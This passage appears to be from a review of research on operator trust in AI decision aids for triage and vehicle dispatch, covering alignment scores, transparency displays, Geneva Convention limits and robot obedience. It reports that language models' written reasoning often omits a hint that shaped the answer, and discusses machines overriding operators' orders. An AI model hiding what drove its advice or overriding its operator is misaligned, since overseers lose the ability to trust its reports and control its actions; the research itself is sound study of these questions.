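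The scale measures perceived alignment and may not separate wrong priorities from wrong facts. One system used to test it, a travel agent, planned a trip to London, Ontario, for a user who wanted London, England, and also ignored the user's wish to save money. The first mistake is factual and the second concerns priorities, but both make the result differ from what the user wanted. The part of the scale about actions and results correlated more strongly with ratings of the system's reliability and competence than with any other trust measure. An officer who sent a vehicle into a flood on the machine's advice might give it a low alignment score even if its priority weights were exactly right.

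### Why agreement is weak evidence of good judgement

Most of the triage studies cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because they deliberately used cases without a correct answer. If one medic rates their trust in a machine 4 out of 5 and another rates it 2, there is no record of right and wrong decisions to check either rating against. Cohn and colleagues nevertheless treat the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness.

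Medics have a reasonable case for trusting a machine that shares their priorities. When a decision depends entirely on how to weigh lives saved against quality of life, and the medic is responsible for the result, the medic's own weighting is the only standard available for judging the machine. But the scenarios supplied estimates of how badly each patient was injured. In the field, a machine would have to work this out from sensors or a hurried description, so it could share a medic's priorities perfectly and still mistake a dying patient for a stable one.

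People have a sensible reason to trust those who agree with them, because agreement on questions of fact is evidence of competence. Suppose a medic is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no medical questions, and a new colleague is either good (right 90 per cent of the time) or no better than a coin toss. If their mistakes are independent, the good colleague will agree with the medic 74 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and the poor one 50 per cent. Five agreements in a row are then about seven times as likely from the good colleague. The same reasoning may mislead people when the agreement is about priorities.

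The inference fails if designers have adjusted the machine to agree with the medic. Such a machine will match the medic's choices between two equally injured patients whether or not it can read a blood pressure, so its agreement is evidence only that the adjustment worked. Participants in the experiments by Cohn and colleagues did not know that some of the decision-makers had been chosen or adjusted to resemble particular profiles, so they had no reason to discount the agreement.

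In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) used a task that had a best answer. Each of 132 people chose 13 of 20 patients to treat. Every patient had points for the severity of their condition, the profit from treatment, and the value of the relationship. Participants had to earn as many points as possible while keeping the relationship total at least 10 points above the profit total, with a heavy penalty for falling short. They then saw the totals achieved by a partner, described as either a person or an automated system, and could adopt the partner's selection or keep their own.

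Of the 66 people whose partner had followed both goals, 39 adopted its selection, compared with none of the 66 whose partner had ignored the relationship rule. Whether the partner was human or automated made no significant difference to how often people delegated.

Participants' apparently excellent judgement may have been a response to the partners' goals, to the quality of their solutions, or to both, because the partner with the right goals also had the best possible solution and the other partner's solution carried the penalty. The experiment does show that people can reject a partner when the display makes its failure obvious.

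The "aligned" partner shared the goals Lee had assigned, but about a third of participants had their own goals. Most of these participants put the sickest patients first, even though they lost an average of 7 points out of 153 by doing so. Several said that severity should always come first in healthcare. For them, the "aligned" partner had the wrong priorities, which may be one reason 27 people turned it down.

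### When a machine with different priorities deserves the work

People often delegate to someone whose priorities differ from their own. An investor may accept a financial adviser's unwelcome fees because the adviser knows more. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that a person deciding whether to delegate to a machine should likewise weigh together how far its values differ from theirs, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach (the options open to it).

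They distinguish delegating every possible decision from delegating only decisions of a particular kind. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that delegating every possible decision makes sense only if the machine prefers one option to another whenever the operator would, knowing exactly what the machine believed and wanted. This condition is very demanding. For a particular kind of decision, the operator can instead compare the average result of delegating with the average result of deciding alone, across the cases likely to arise.

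In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability. Alice can open it and take the points, or leave it. With no other information, she always opens it and gains 2 points on average. Bob, who could decide for her, learns one of the values that is not in the box. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, she would gain an average of 2.33 points by delegating to him. But Bob values an opened box at either 4 points more or 3 points less than Alice does, with equal probability. The example's payoffs imply that delegating to this Bob brings her only 1.92 points on average. She should decide for herself, because she would gain 0.33 points from his information but lose 0.41 from his different values.

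The armoured-robot task shows how accuracy changes the loss from different priorities. Suppose 30 per cent of sites contain a gunman, and a searcher gives health a weight of 0.9. Using protection always brings a loss of 1 because of the delay, and meeting a gunman without it brings a loss of 9. With no other information, the searcher should use protection everywhere, for a loss of 1 per site.

Suppose the searcher can hand the decision to a machine with a scanner. One machine has the same health weight as the searcher, 0.9, and recommends protection when the chance of a gunman is above 11 per cent. Another has a weight of 0.7 and recommends protection only when the chance is above 43 per cent. The table shows the searcher's average loss per site, so lower is better.

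| Scanner | Machine that shares the searcher's weight (0.9) | Machine with a different weight (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right 60% of the time, and the machine allows for this | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| Right 60% of the time, but the machine assumes 95% | 1.54 | 1.54 |

With the good scanner, the chance of a gunman is 89 per cent after an alarm and 2 per cent after an all-clear, so both machines give the same advice despite their different priorities. With the poor scanner, the chances are 39 and 22 per cent. Both fall between the machines' thresholds, so the like-minded machine always recommends protection and the other never does.

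The bottom row should worry a designer. The machine that shares the searcher's priorities relies too heavily on a poor scanner, and the searcher does worse with it than with no machine. The searcher would do much better with a machine that had the wrong weight and a good scanner. But searchers who judge machines by shared priorities may choose the worse one.

Accuracy cannot make up for every difference in priorities. A machine with a health weight of 0.5 would never recommend protection and would leave this searcher 2.70 worse off per site, however accurate its scanner was.

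Delegating can also make sense when the other party has more options. In another example by Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Alice can choose from three boxes while Bob can choose from those three and two more, both good. The average gain rises from 0.67 points per box to 1.90 when Bob decides. A search robot that can approach a building from the roof might offer a similar advantage. But extra options can also do harm, since some of them may be worse.

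The operator needs estimates of both alignment and accuracy to use this method. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trial and error in repeated, low-stakes tasks, but acknowledge that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. With a triage machine, for example, the mistakes a surgeon would have to learn from could kill patients.

### An experiment that could settle the question

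To find out whether sharing an operator's priorities earns a machine more trust than it deserves, researchers need to vary the match in priorities and the machine's factual accuracy independently. Each participant would work with four machines, covering every combination of matched or mismatched priorities and high or low accuracy. To avoid the problem in Lee's study, researchers would have to define the match by the participant's own priorities, measured on two separate days beforehand.

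The two-vehicle task would suit this because researchers can produce the same bad advice in different ways. An officer whose weights are 40/40/20 should send B. A matched machine that misses a condition and scores B's discoverability at 50 instead of 20 will recommend A, which then has the lower total (46 against 48). A mismatched machine with the right scores but weights of 80/10/10 will also recommend A. Researchers could also have the mismatched machine make factual errors as large as the matched machine's, on missions where those errors reverse its advice too.

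The most important comparison is how often officers reject advice based on a factual error from each machine. If their trust is well calibrated, they should catch as many of these errors from the matched machine as from the mismatched one. If they catch fewer from the matched machine, the shared priorities have made them less careful about the facts. Officers would first need to work with each machine long enough for trust to form, and the errors would have to be equally easy to spot on both displays.

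The experiment is feasible. Suppose officers reject 60 per cent of factual errors from the mismatched machine and 50 per cent from the matched one. If every decision were independent, researchers would need about 385 errors from each machine for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Sixty-four participants who each saw six errors from each machine would provide 384. If one recommendation in ten contained such an error, each participant would need to complete 60 missions with each machine, spread over several sessions. Decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so the actual number of errors needed would depend on how much individuals differed.

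Researchers should also tell half of the participants how each mission turned out. Officers who see the results might learn to distrust a machine that shares their priorities but has poor information, and training with feedback could then be enough to correct the problem. If they still accepted its errors, personalising a machine's priorities would have a drawback that researchers could not have detected from the trust ratings collected so far.

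## Do transparent displays help operators reject bad advice?

A trust rating cannot show whether an operator would catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose two officers both rate their trust in a machine 4 out of 5 and accept nearly all of its correct advice, but the first rejects 75 per cent of its wrong advice and the second only 20 per cent. When the machine is wrong, the second officer will usually follow its advice and send the vehicle into the flood. There is also no way to say which rating on a five-point scale is appropriate for a machine that is right three times out of four.

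People don't always act on the trust they report, either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship with advice from a collision-avoidance aid. Students' trust in the aid correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed it, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) let 17 military aviators switch on automation for any of four simulated cockpit tasks. Trust questionnaires did not predict how much the aviators used the automation. The type of task did, and aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. A study of 17 people could easily miss a moderate link, but the result is a reason not to use a questionnaire in place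 of a record of what people did.

### Sensitivity and bias

Such a record gives hit rates and correct rejection rates, but a change in either can have two causes. An officer who starts accepting more correct advice may have become better at recognising it, or more willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two causes.

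In the theory, each piece of advice gives the officer an impression of how good it is. Correct advice makes a better impression on average, but some wrong advice looks better than some correct advice. The officer accepts advice when the impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions made by correct and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, the officer cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice. Bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means the officer leans towards accepting.

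If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that the officer accepts (1 minus the correct rejection rate), then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For an officer who accepts 86 per cent of correct advice and 28 per cent of wrong advice, the two z values are 1.08 and −0.58. Sensitivity is 1.66 and bias is −0.25.

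Operators can be right to lean towards accepting advice. If the machine is right three times out of four, and accepting wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting correct advice, an officer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should lean that way. With the same machine, if accepting wrong advice is three times as harmful, the extra harm offsets the machine's accuracy and the officer should lean neither way. A designer therefore needs to know how often the machine is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake would be to judge whether operators accept too much.

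### What the fuller vehicle display changed

In Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle-management experiment, 131 students used both the basic display and the fuller one, which showed how the machine had calculated its scores. The machine recommended the right vehicle on 75 per cent of missions. The students knew only that it was "reasonably reliable", but after each mission they found out whether its advice and their own choice had been correct.

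| Average result | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

*Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) fixes a table in the original article that had the two hit rates swapped. The sensitivities are slightly higher than those the formula gives when applied to the average rates, because the researchers calculated sensitivity for each person and then averaged the results.

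The fuller display raised the hit rate by about five percentage points but did not significantly change the correct rejection rate. Out of 25 wrong recommendations, a typical student accepted about seven with either display. With the fuller display, students also trusted the machine more, although it was no more reliable.

Overall accuracy was 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.72, or 82.5 per cent, with the basic display and 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73, or 86.5 per cent, with the fuller one. Both are well above the 75 per cent that a student would have scored by accepting all the advice. But students chose the right vehicle 82 to 84 per cent of the time in the 20 practice missions they completed without the machine. Advice on the basic display therefore hardly improved their choices, though it saved them time. The students were still learning during those practice missions, so with more experience they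 might have done better alone.

The students became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but they also became more willing to accept advice in general. The formulas for d′ and c can be used to roughly estimate the effect each change would have had alone.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 86% | 72% |
| If students had only become readier to accept | 91% | 63% |
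| If students had only become better at telling advice apart | 89% | 77% |
| Fuller display | 91% | 73% |

The fuller display therefore helped students judge the advice as well as making them readier to accept it, so critics who suspect that transparency only makes advice more persuasive are partly right. If that had been the only effect, students would have rejected about 63 per cent of the wrong advice. Their greater readiness to accept advice cancelled nearly all the improvement they could have made in catching errors.

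The fuller display's design may have contributed to this. When the machine missed a flood, the "better" label and the green border could both mark the wrong vehicle. A student who glanced at them would have seen the machine's conclusion repeated in two more places, while the evidence against it was a missing symbol.

Fuller displays have sometimes helped people reject wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which researchers told people beforehand how reliable the machine would be. A fuller display improved correct rejections when the machine was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. People may read the machine's calculations more carefully when they expect mistakes. In another vehicle experiment, however, more transparency lowered both sensitivity and the correct rejection rate.

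### Showing the machine's confidence

The students who also saw the machine's confidence labels were no more accurate overall and no faster than the others. They used the labels, accepting more good and bad advice when the machine was highly confident, but their ability to tell good advice from bad stayed about the same.

The labels were accurate. The table compares students' accuracy, calculated from their hit and correct rejection rates, with the accuracy they would have had by accepting all the advice.

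| Advice | Accept everything | Students with the basic display | Students with the fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 81% | 83% |

Checking the machine's less confident advice was clearly worthwhile. With highly confident advice, students using the basic display would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all of it, because they rejected more correct recommendations than wrong ones. But they would then have accepted every confident error, which is dangerous if one error could lead to the loss of a vehicle. Even when checking, students accepted 38 per cent of confident errors with the basic display and 33 per cent with the fuller one.

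Confidence displays have worked better where low confidence meant the advice was probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice on dealing with ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, and some pilots did the opposite of it. Doing the opposite would be right 75 per cent of the time in that study, but only 40 per cent in the vehicle task.

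Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit when they added confidence figures to their ship-steering aid in a second experiment, with 56 students. Students who saw the figures accepted 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 per cent for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figures may not have helped because they ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the aid's actual accuracy ranged from about 59 per cent on the hardest problems to 100 per cent on the easiest. A student could see "78 per cent" on a type of problem that the aid always got right.

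### Letting people choose how much to see

If people skim a full display that is always on the screen, they might read it more carefully after asking for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. Both experiments used a version of the vehicle task in which the advice was right 80 per cent of the time. The students had to use the basic display in some missions and the fuller one in others, and in the rest they could choose.

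When students could choose whether to open the fuller display, they did so on only 41 per cent of missions, although it took no extra time to load and did not clutter the screen. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened it and 12 opened it every time. In the first experiment, students opened it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often for missions marked as high-risk, even though a mistake on those would cost them more of their bonus. Another study with the same kind of bonus found that higher stakes made people check more and reject more wrong advice, so the effect of stakes is uncertain.

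Having the choice did not make students more accurate than using either fixed display. When the researchers imposed the fuller display in the first experiment, hit rates rose from 88 to 92 per cent, but correct rejections were, if anything, slightly lower than with the basic one. The second experiment showed some sign that the fuller display takes practice. Students who used it in the first block of missions were no better at telling good advice from bad than students who started with the basic display, but in the last block they were.

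Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones from the same research programme. On average, the fuller display improved hit rates and sensitivity, made correct decisions faster and raised trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the machine and did not improve correct rejections. The consistency is useful, but all six experiments used the same or a very similar task, so the pooled result provides little evidence about other machines.

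### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

Two teams have combined results from a wider range of tasks and reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found that transparency helps. According to Pharmer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that analysis, transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed, and people also depended on the automation more. Rajabiyazdi's analysis of ten studies was inconclusive.

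The results differ partly because the analyses combined different sets of studies. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, reports that the favourable analysis included 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi's own search found 46 suitable experiments, of which 30 measured task performance. One experiment might add a single line about what the machine is doing, while another might add its reasoning, forecast and uncertainty. Rajabiyazdi therefore sorted the comparisons by how many kinds of information they added, and the analysis of ten studies appears to cover those that added just one. This makes the studies easier to compare, but it leaves fewer of them and tests a smaller change than the fuller vehicle display, which added several kinds of information.

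The ten studies did not show an average benefit, but they are too few to rule one out. However, researchers tend to publish successes more readily than failures, which could make transparency look better than it is. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this or assessed the quality of the studies. In a separate experiment by Rajabiyazdi, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system. Seeing how much weight the machine gave to each sensor reading, the rules it followed, or both did not help them.

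The two conclusions are also closer than they seem, because a display can improve overall performance without helping operators reject wrong advice. The imaginary display in the earlier table only made people readier to accept advice, so hits rose from 86 to 91 per cent and correct rejections fell from 72 to 63 per cent. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, overall accuracy still rises from 84.6 to 88.2 per cent. A meta-analysis of accuracy would count that display as a success even though operators accepted more wrong advice. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports that Sargent and colleagues found benefits, but also a possible increase in over-reliance when the machine was wrong. That finding fits the pooled vehicle experiments better than the simple conclusion that transparency works.

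### Who has attention to spare

An average can also hide large differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) tested three levels of transparency in a vehicle task and measured participants' attention control, which includes the ability to stay focused on what matters and ignore distractions. More transparency improved the decisions of people with better attention control but did not help those with worse control. Employers could select or train operators for this ability. But someone with good attention control in a quiet laboratory may have little attention left in a cockpit, so designers also need to test displays on people who are busy.

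*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a study by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues published by a US Army laboratory in November 2025, had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once: watch for warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target, and manage fuel. Automation could take over some of this work when the pilot's workload became too high. In some sessions a display explained the automation's state and reasons, and in others it revealed much less. The study also varied whether the automation asked before taking over.

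The transparent display increased the pilots' workload, whereas the fuller display in the vehicle experiment had reduced it. Pilots also understood the situation better with the less informative display. Transparency alone did not significantly raise trust, which depended mainly on whether the automation asked before taking over a task. The most likely reason for the difference between the experiments is that the students had only one task and the extra information did part of it for them, while the pilots had one more panel to watch. However, because the pilots' automation took over tasks, the study is better evidence about workload than about catching bad advice.

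Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding explanations by default and letting pilots call them up. That would avoid the extra workload, but the students' choices suggest that people open a fuller display when a problem looks hard, and some of the worst errors are in advice that looks routine. If the machine has missed a flood on an otherwise easy mission, the officer has no obvious reason to ask for more information.

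### Attempts to make people check

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence themselves, for instance by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Others try to help people better understand the machine and its reliability.

Miller proposes removing the recommendation, which is another way to make people consider the evidence. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) compared vehicle displays with and without a recommendation. Without one, people seemed to study the supporting information more closely, as Miller would expect. But they were slower and less accurate, and the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. This was a hard test of Miller's approach,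 because the deadlines were short and the approach is meant for unhurried decisions. The results still suggest that an officer with a queue of missions would lose more from having no recommendation than they would gain from closer reading.

Another approach is to warn people when their trust seems wrong. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), one group of participants in the vehicle task received feedback on their trust. If it was inappropriate, they were told to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their decisions more accurate or add to the benefit of a fuller display, possibly because an instruction to check carefully does not specify what to look for. A message such as "the machine's time score for A does not include the flood" would be specific, but a machine that could produce it would not have missed the flood. A second system with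 its own source of road data might be able to provide such a message.

Operators might take a more active part if they could correct the facts behind a machine's advice and watch the advice change. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this with a two-stage model. The model first estimates whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows features that doctors recognise, such as scale or plaque, and then uses those features to predict whether the lesion is malignant. A doctor who disagrees about a feature can move a slider, and the prediction updates immediately.

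Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, some of them trainees, each judged ten photographs, on which the model was 70 per cent accurate. Another 104 people played blackjack with advice from a similar model, and 52 of them could correct how it had read the cards. Seeing and correcting the features brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Furby and colleagues found that correcting the model often increased people's trust in it, sometimes without good reason.

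Five of the 12 doctors and 29 of the 52 blackjack players never touched the sliders. Among those who did, only 14 of the doctors' 93 adjustments changed the predicted diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 changed the suggested move. Some of these adjustments were experiments rather than corrections, but Furby and colleagues also found that the model did not combine the features the way people did. A doctor can correct a feature and still get the wrong diagnosis if the model gives that feature too little weight. Similarly, an officer who corrects A's travel time can still get bad advice if the machine's priorities are wrong.

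### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can explain advice in ordinary sentences, which people may find easier to follow than bar graphs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people relied on an AI system appropriately, by accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice. Adding written explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The experiment also found that splitting the advice up to show what the system had concluded from each kind of data led people to override fewer of the system's mistakes.

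A written explanation also may not describe what produced the advice. In the vehicle task, the bars showed the numbers the machine had used. A language model's reasons are more text from the same model, and they can be fluent and sensible while leaving out the deciding factor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model used a hint to reach its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but a designer can run the same kind of test on any model. For triage, the designer could change only a casualty's unit. If the recommendation changes and the reasons mention only the injuries, a medic should not rely on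 those reasons to learn the machine's priorities.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the language model does. In the triage systems where the model only scores each option and a formula selects one, the display can show the scores and the target that determined the result. The medic still has to judge whether the scores are reasonable, but can see how they led to the advice.

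### A ship's aid that ignored the rules

The pooled vehicle experiments tested only factual errors, so they cannot show whether a display helps people reject advice based on the wrong priorities. The MAHALO project provides a hint, because air traffic controllers who preferred a different separation between aircraft tended to respond worse to the advice when they could see more of the reasoning behind it.

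The ship-steering aid is a closer case because an early version left out a priority altogether. It recommended turning left or right to keep a safe distance from another ship with as little detour as possible. It did not account for a navigation rule the students using it had learned, that the ship giving way should pass behind the other one, which usually means turning right. Students followed 89 per cent of its advice to turn right, but much less of its advice to turn left.

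Pharmer and colleagues then tested a version that counted the rule equally with safety and efficiency, and told students so. Students followed 72 per cent of its correct advice on turning, up from 66 per cent for turning advice in the earlier study. They also followed less of its wrong advice, 68 per cent compared with 85. They followed 61 per cent of its correct advice to turn left, but it is unclear how much that changed, because Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier figure for left turns as 63 per cent in one place and 48 in another. The two studies also used separate groups of students, and because the calculation and the instructions changed together, the comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

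Still, the students who used the early version acted as though they had spotted the missing priority, even without a display of the weights. They could do so because the rule was simple and a left turn visibly broke it. Most priority errors are harder to see. For example, nothing on the map looks wrong if a machine gives time a weight of 80 per cent when the officer would give it 40.

The researchers counted the refusals to turn left as mistakes because the left turn was better by the aid's measures of safety and efficiency, and students who refused it passed closer to the other ship. But a student who believed ships should keep to the rules, so that other crews can predict their movements, might have called the same refusal a correct rejection.

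## Whose priorities should the machine follow?

Whether the students were right to refuse the left turns depends on whose standard applies. The standard for judging any machine's advice could come from the operator, the operator's profession or organisation, the law, or the people affected by the result.

### The case for each candidate

The operator has to answer for the decision and can usually see the case firsthand. A medic beside a casualty may notice something the rule-makers didn't foresee, and it seems unfair to hold medics responsible for choices that follow from somebody else's priorities.

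The main argument for following the organisation's priorities is consistency. If every machine copies its own medic, two casualties with the same wound may get different treatment because they arrived on different shifts. Headquarters may also know something the medic doesn't, such as that forty more wounded are on the way. Many armies already divide priorities between levels through mission command, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces back to the Prussian army. Commanders set the purpose, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and subordinates decide how to act within them.

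The law protects people whom both the operator and the organisation may have reasons to neglect. An army that always treated its own wounded first would be consistent, but it would not be protecting wounded enemies.

Patients have the most at stake, and in ordinary medicine their wishes carry great weight. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) looks at AI agents that could make care decisions for patients who no longer can. It notes that human proxies, who by policy should be faithful to the patient's wishes, often reinterpret or override them under stress. McVay and colleagues list support for patient advocates among the possible uses of their triage research, so a machine might one day follow the patient's profile instead of the medic's.

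Battlefield casualties are harder to consult because they may be unconscious and are competing for the same medic. It makes more sense to ask people about the rule beforehand, when nobody knows who will be hurt. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in society. Similarly, a soldier who did not know which side's medic would arrive first would have little reason to choose a rule that favours the medic's own unit.

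### What the Geneva Convention allows

McVay and colleagues measure four attributes, including affiliation focus (favouring one's own unit) and merit focus (favouring those not to blame). Both conflict with the First Geneva Convention of 1949.

The Convention protects wounded and sick members of armed forces and some others, such as war correspondents and contractors who accompany them. The UK's *Geneva Conventions Act 1957* reproduces the text. Article 12 requires each side to care for the wounded in its power without adverse distinction based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. Under the same article, "only urgent medical reasons will authorise priority in the order of treatment". According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), nationality does not justify priority.

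A medic who treats a comrade's broken arm before an enemy's severe bleeding plainly breaks this rule. Most of the probes concern closer cases, in which the two patients' injuries are comparable. The text allows only medical reasons for priority, so using a casualty's unit to break the tie is hard to defend, although one could argue that medics are free to choose when medicine gives them no order to follow. Using the unit is hard to defend even when both casualties are on the same side, because belonging to the medic's unit is no more a medical reason than nationality is. Being nearest isn't a medical reason either, but somebody has to go first, and treating the nearest casualty does not rank people by side.

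Blame fails the same test, because a soldier who carelessly caused an explosion may be bleeding as badly as the soldier who tried to stop it. The Convention does not cover the armed robber and the shop clerk in the ambulance scenario, which involves no armed conflict, but ordinary medical guidelines support the same conclusion. *When do caregivers ignore the veil of ignorance?* (Gold, Greenberg and colleagues, 2021) describes conventional triage guidelines as requiring treatment by medical necessity alone, and tests whether other values influence caregivers' choices.

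The Convention even overrides the wishes of the people it protects. Under Article 7, the wounded cannot give up their rights, so a captor could not escape Article 12 by persuading wounded prisoners, whose consent means little, to be treated last.

The other two attributes leave more room for personal judgement.

| Attribute | What the Convention requires | Room for the medic's own priorities |
|---|---|---|
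| Affiliation focus | Only urgent medical reasons can set the order of treatment | None in the order of treatment |
| Merit focus | The same | None in the order of treatment |
| Search or stay | The parties must search for the wounded without delay (Article 15), but no article fixes when a medic should leave one patient to look for others | Some |
| Personal safety | Nobody may wilfully leave the wounded without care (Article 12), but the article does not fix how much danger a medic must accept | Some, within orders |

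### Measuring a bias and acting on it

A conflict with the Convention begins when a designer makes a machine act on a medic's preference for their own unit. Researchers do not break the Convention by measuring how strong that preference is, or by using the score to predict what the medic will do in virtual reality. The programme's stated aim makes the conflict a real possibility, since McVay and colleagues describe setting AI to decide as a particular expert would.

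Such a preference is still worth studying. DARPA is looking for attributes that predict trust, and these may include some that no army should copy. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek presents the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. If medics trust machines that share their loyalty to their unit, designers need to know, because that trust would be inappropriate. Hu and colleagues also use their scenarios to test which way language models lean without instructions, and an army should check whether its triage software favours one side. A trainer could use the same scores to warn medics about their own biases.

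The programme has its own ethical oversight. DARPA made policy and ethics one of the programme's four technical areas (DARPA, 2022) and gave that work to a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses (DARPA, 2023). Hu and colleagues keep a record of their design decisions and warn that others could use similar methods to align models for malicious purposes.

These precautions matter because changing one number can be enough to turn a measurement into an action. In the example of the soldier and the enemy, a high target for ingroup bias was enough to put the soldier first, because the formula does not include how badly each patient is hurt unless the designer adds it separately.

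To make the machine neutral, the designer has to remove the ingroup bias attribute from the formula. Setting its target to zero would instead make the machine choose the enemy, even if the soldier were closer to death, because treating the enemy first scored 0 for ingroup bias in that example.

### When a machine should depart from an order

Even a machine that serves only its operator might sometimes do better by disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round, infers the person's weights from these orders, and then decides whether to obey.

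Suppose an officer chooses between a fast vehicle, A, and a well-hidden one, B, on five similar missions. The machine starts by treating the officer's weights as equally likely to favour either vehicle, and assumes that the officer orders the favoured one 80 per cent of the time. The officer orders B four times and then A. This sequence is 64 times as likely if the weights favour B (0.8⁴ × 0.2 compared with 0.2⁴ × 0.8). An obedient machine would now send A, whereas one that acted on its estimate would send B, with a 98 per cent chance of matching the officer's real priorities.

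Milli and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The best robot acts on the average of its estimates of the weights. On average, it does better than an obedient robot unless the person always gives the best order, in which case it does equally well. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

The proof assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome, that the person knows their own weights, and that those weights never change. It also assumes that the rounds are independent, and that the robot has the right list of objectives and an accurate model of how the person makes mistakes. An officer could easily break these assumptions by changing their mind before the fifth mission, or by hearing that B has engine trouble. The kidney experiments also give reason to doubt that people have exact, fixed weights to infer.

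The list of objectives matters most. In simulations, robots that were missing some of the person's objectives disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. For example, suppose the officer orders the use of a vehicle that is slower, easier to discover and uses more fuel than the alternative. No weights on those three objectives could justify the order, so the robot would refuse it. But the officer may be keeping the other vehicle away from a school, an objective that nobody gave the robot. In the same simulations, robots with extra, irrelevant objectives obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

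Milli and colleagues propose a check for this problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether any set of weights could justify it. If many of the orders fit no set of weights, the robot is probably missing an objective and should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now.

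They take the operator's priorities as the goal, so their result does not settle whose priorities should count. A robot that learned a medic's loyalty to their unit and acted on it perfectly would be ideal by this measure.

Disobedience also has drawbacks that the proof leaves out. An officer can plan more easily around a vehicle that always goes where it is sent than around one that sometimes stays behind because the machine has sent another. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, identifies unpredictability as one of the main risks that researchers associate with autonomous machines.

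Responsibility also becomes less clear. If the officer orders A but the machine sends B and B is lost, the officer can fairly deny choosing B. The designers can reply that the machine acted on the officer's past orders. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that delegation can shift accountability and affect how ethically people behave.

The machine can usually avoid these problems by asking. A message such as "You usually send B on missions like this. Send A?" would let the officer correct a mistake in a second or two and would leave the choice with the officer. A machine should override an order without asking only when there is no time to ask and the operator has agreed to it beforehand, as pilots do with systems that pull an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

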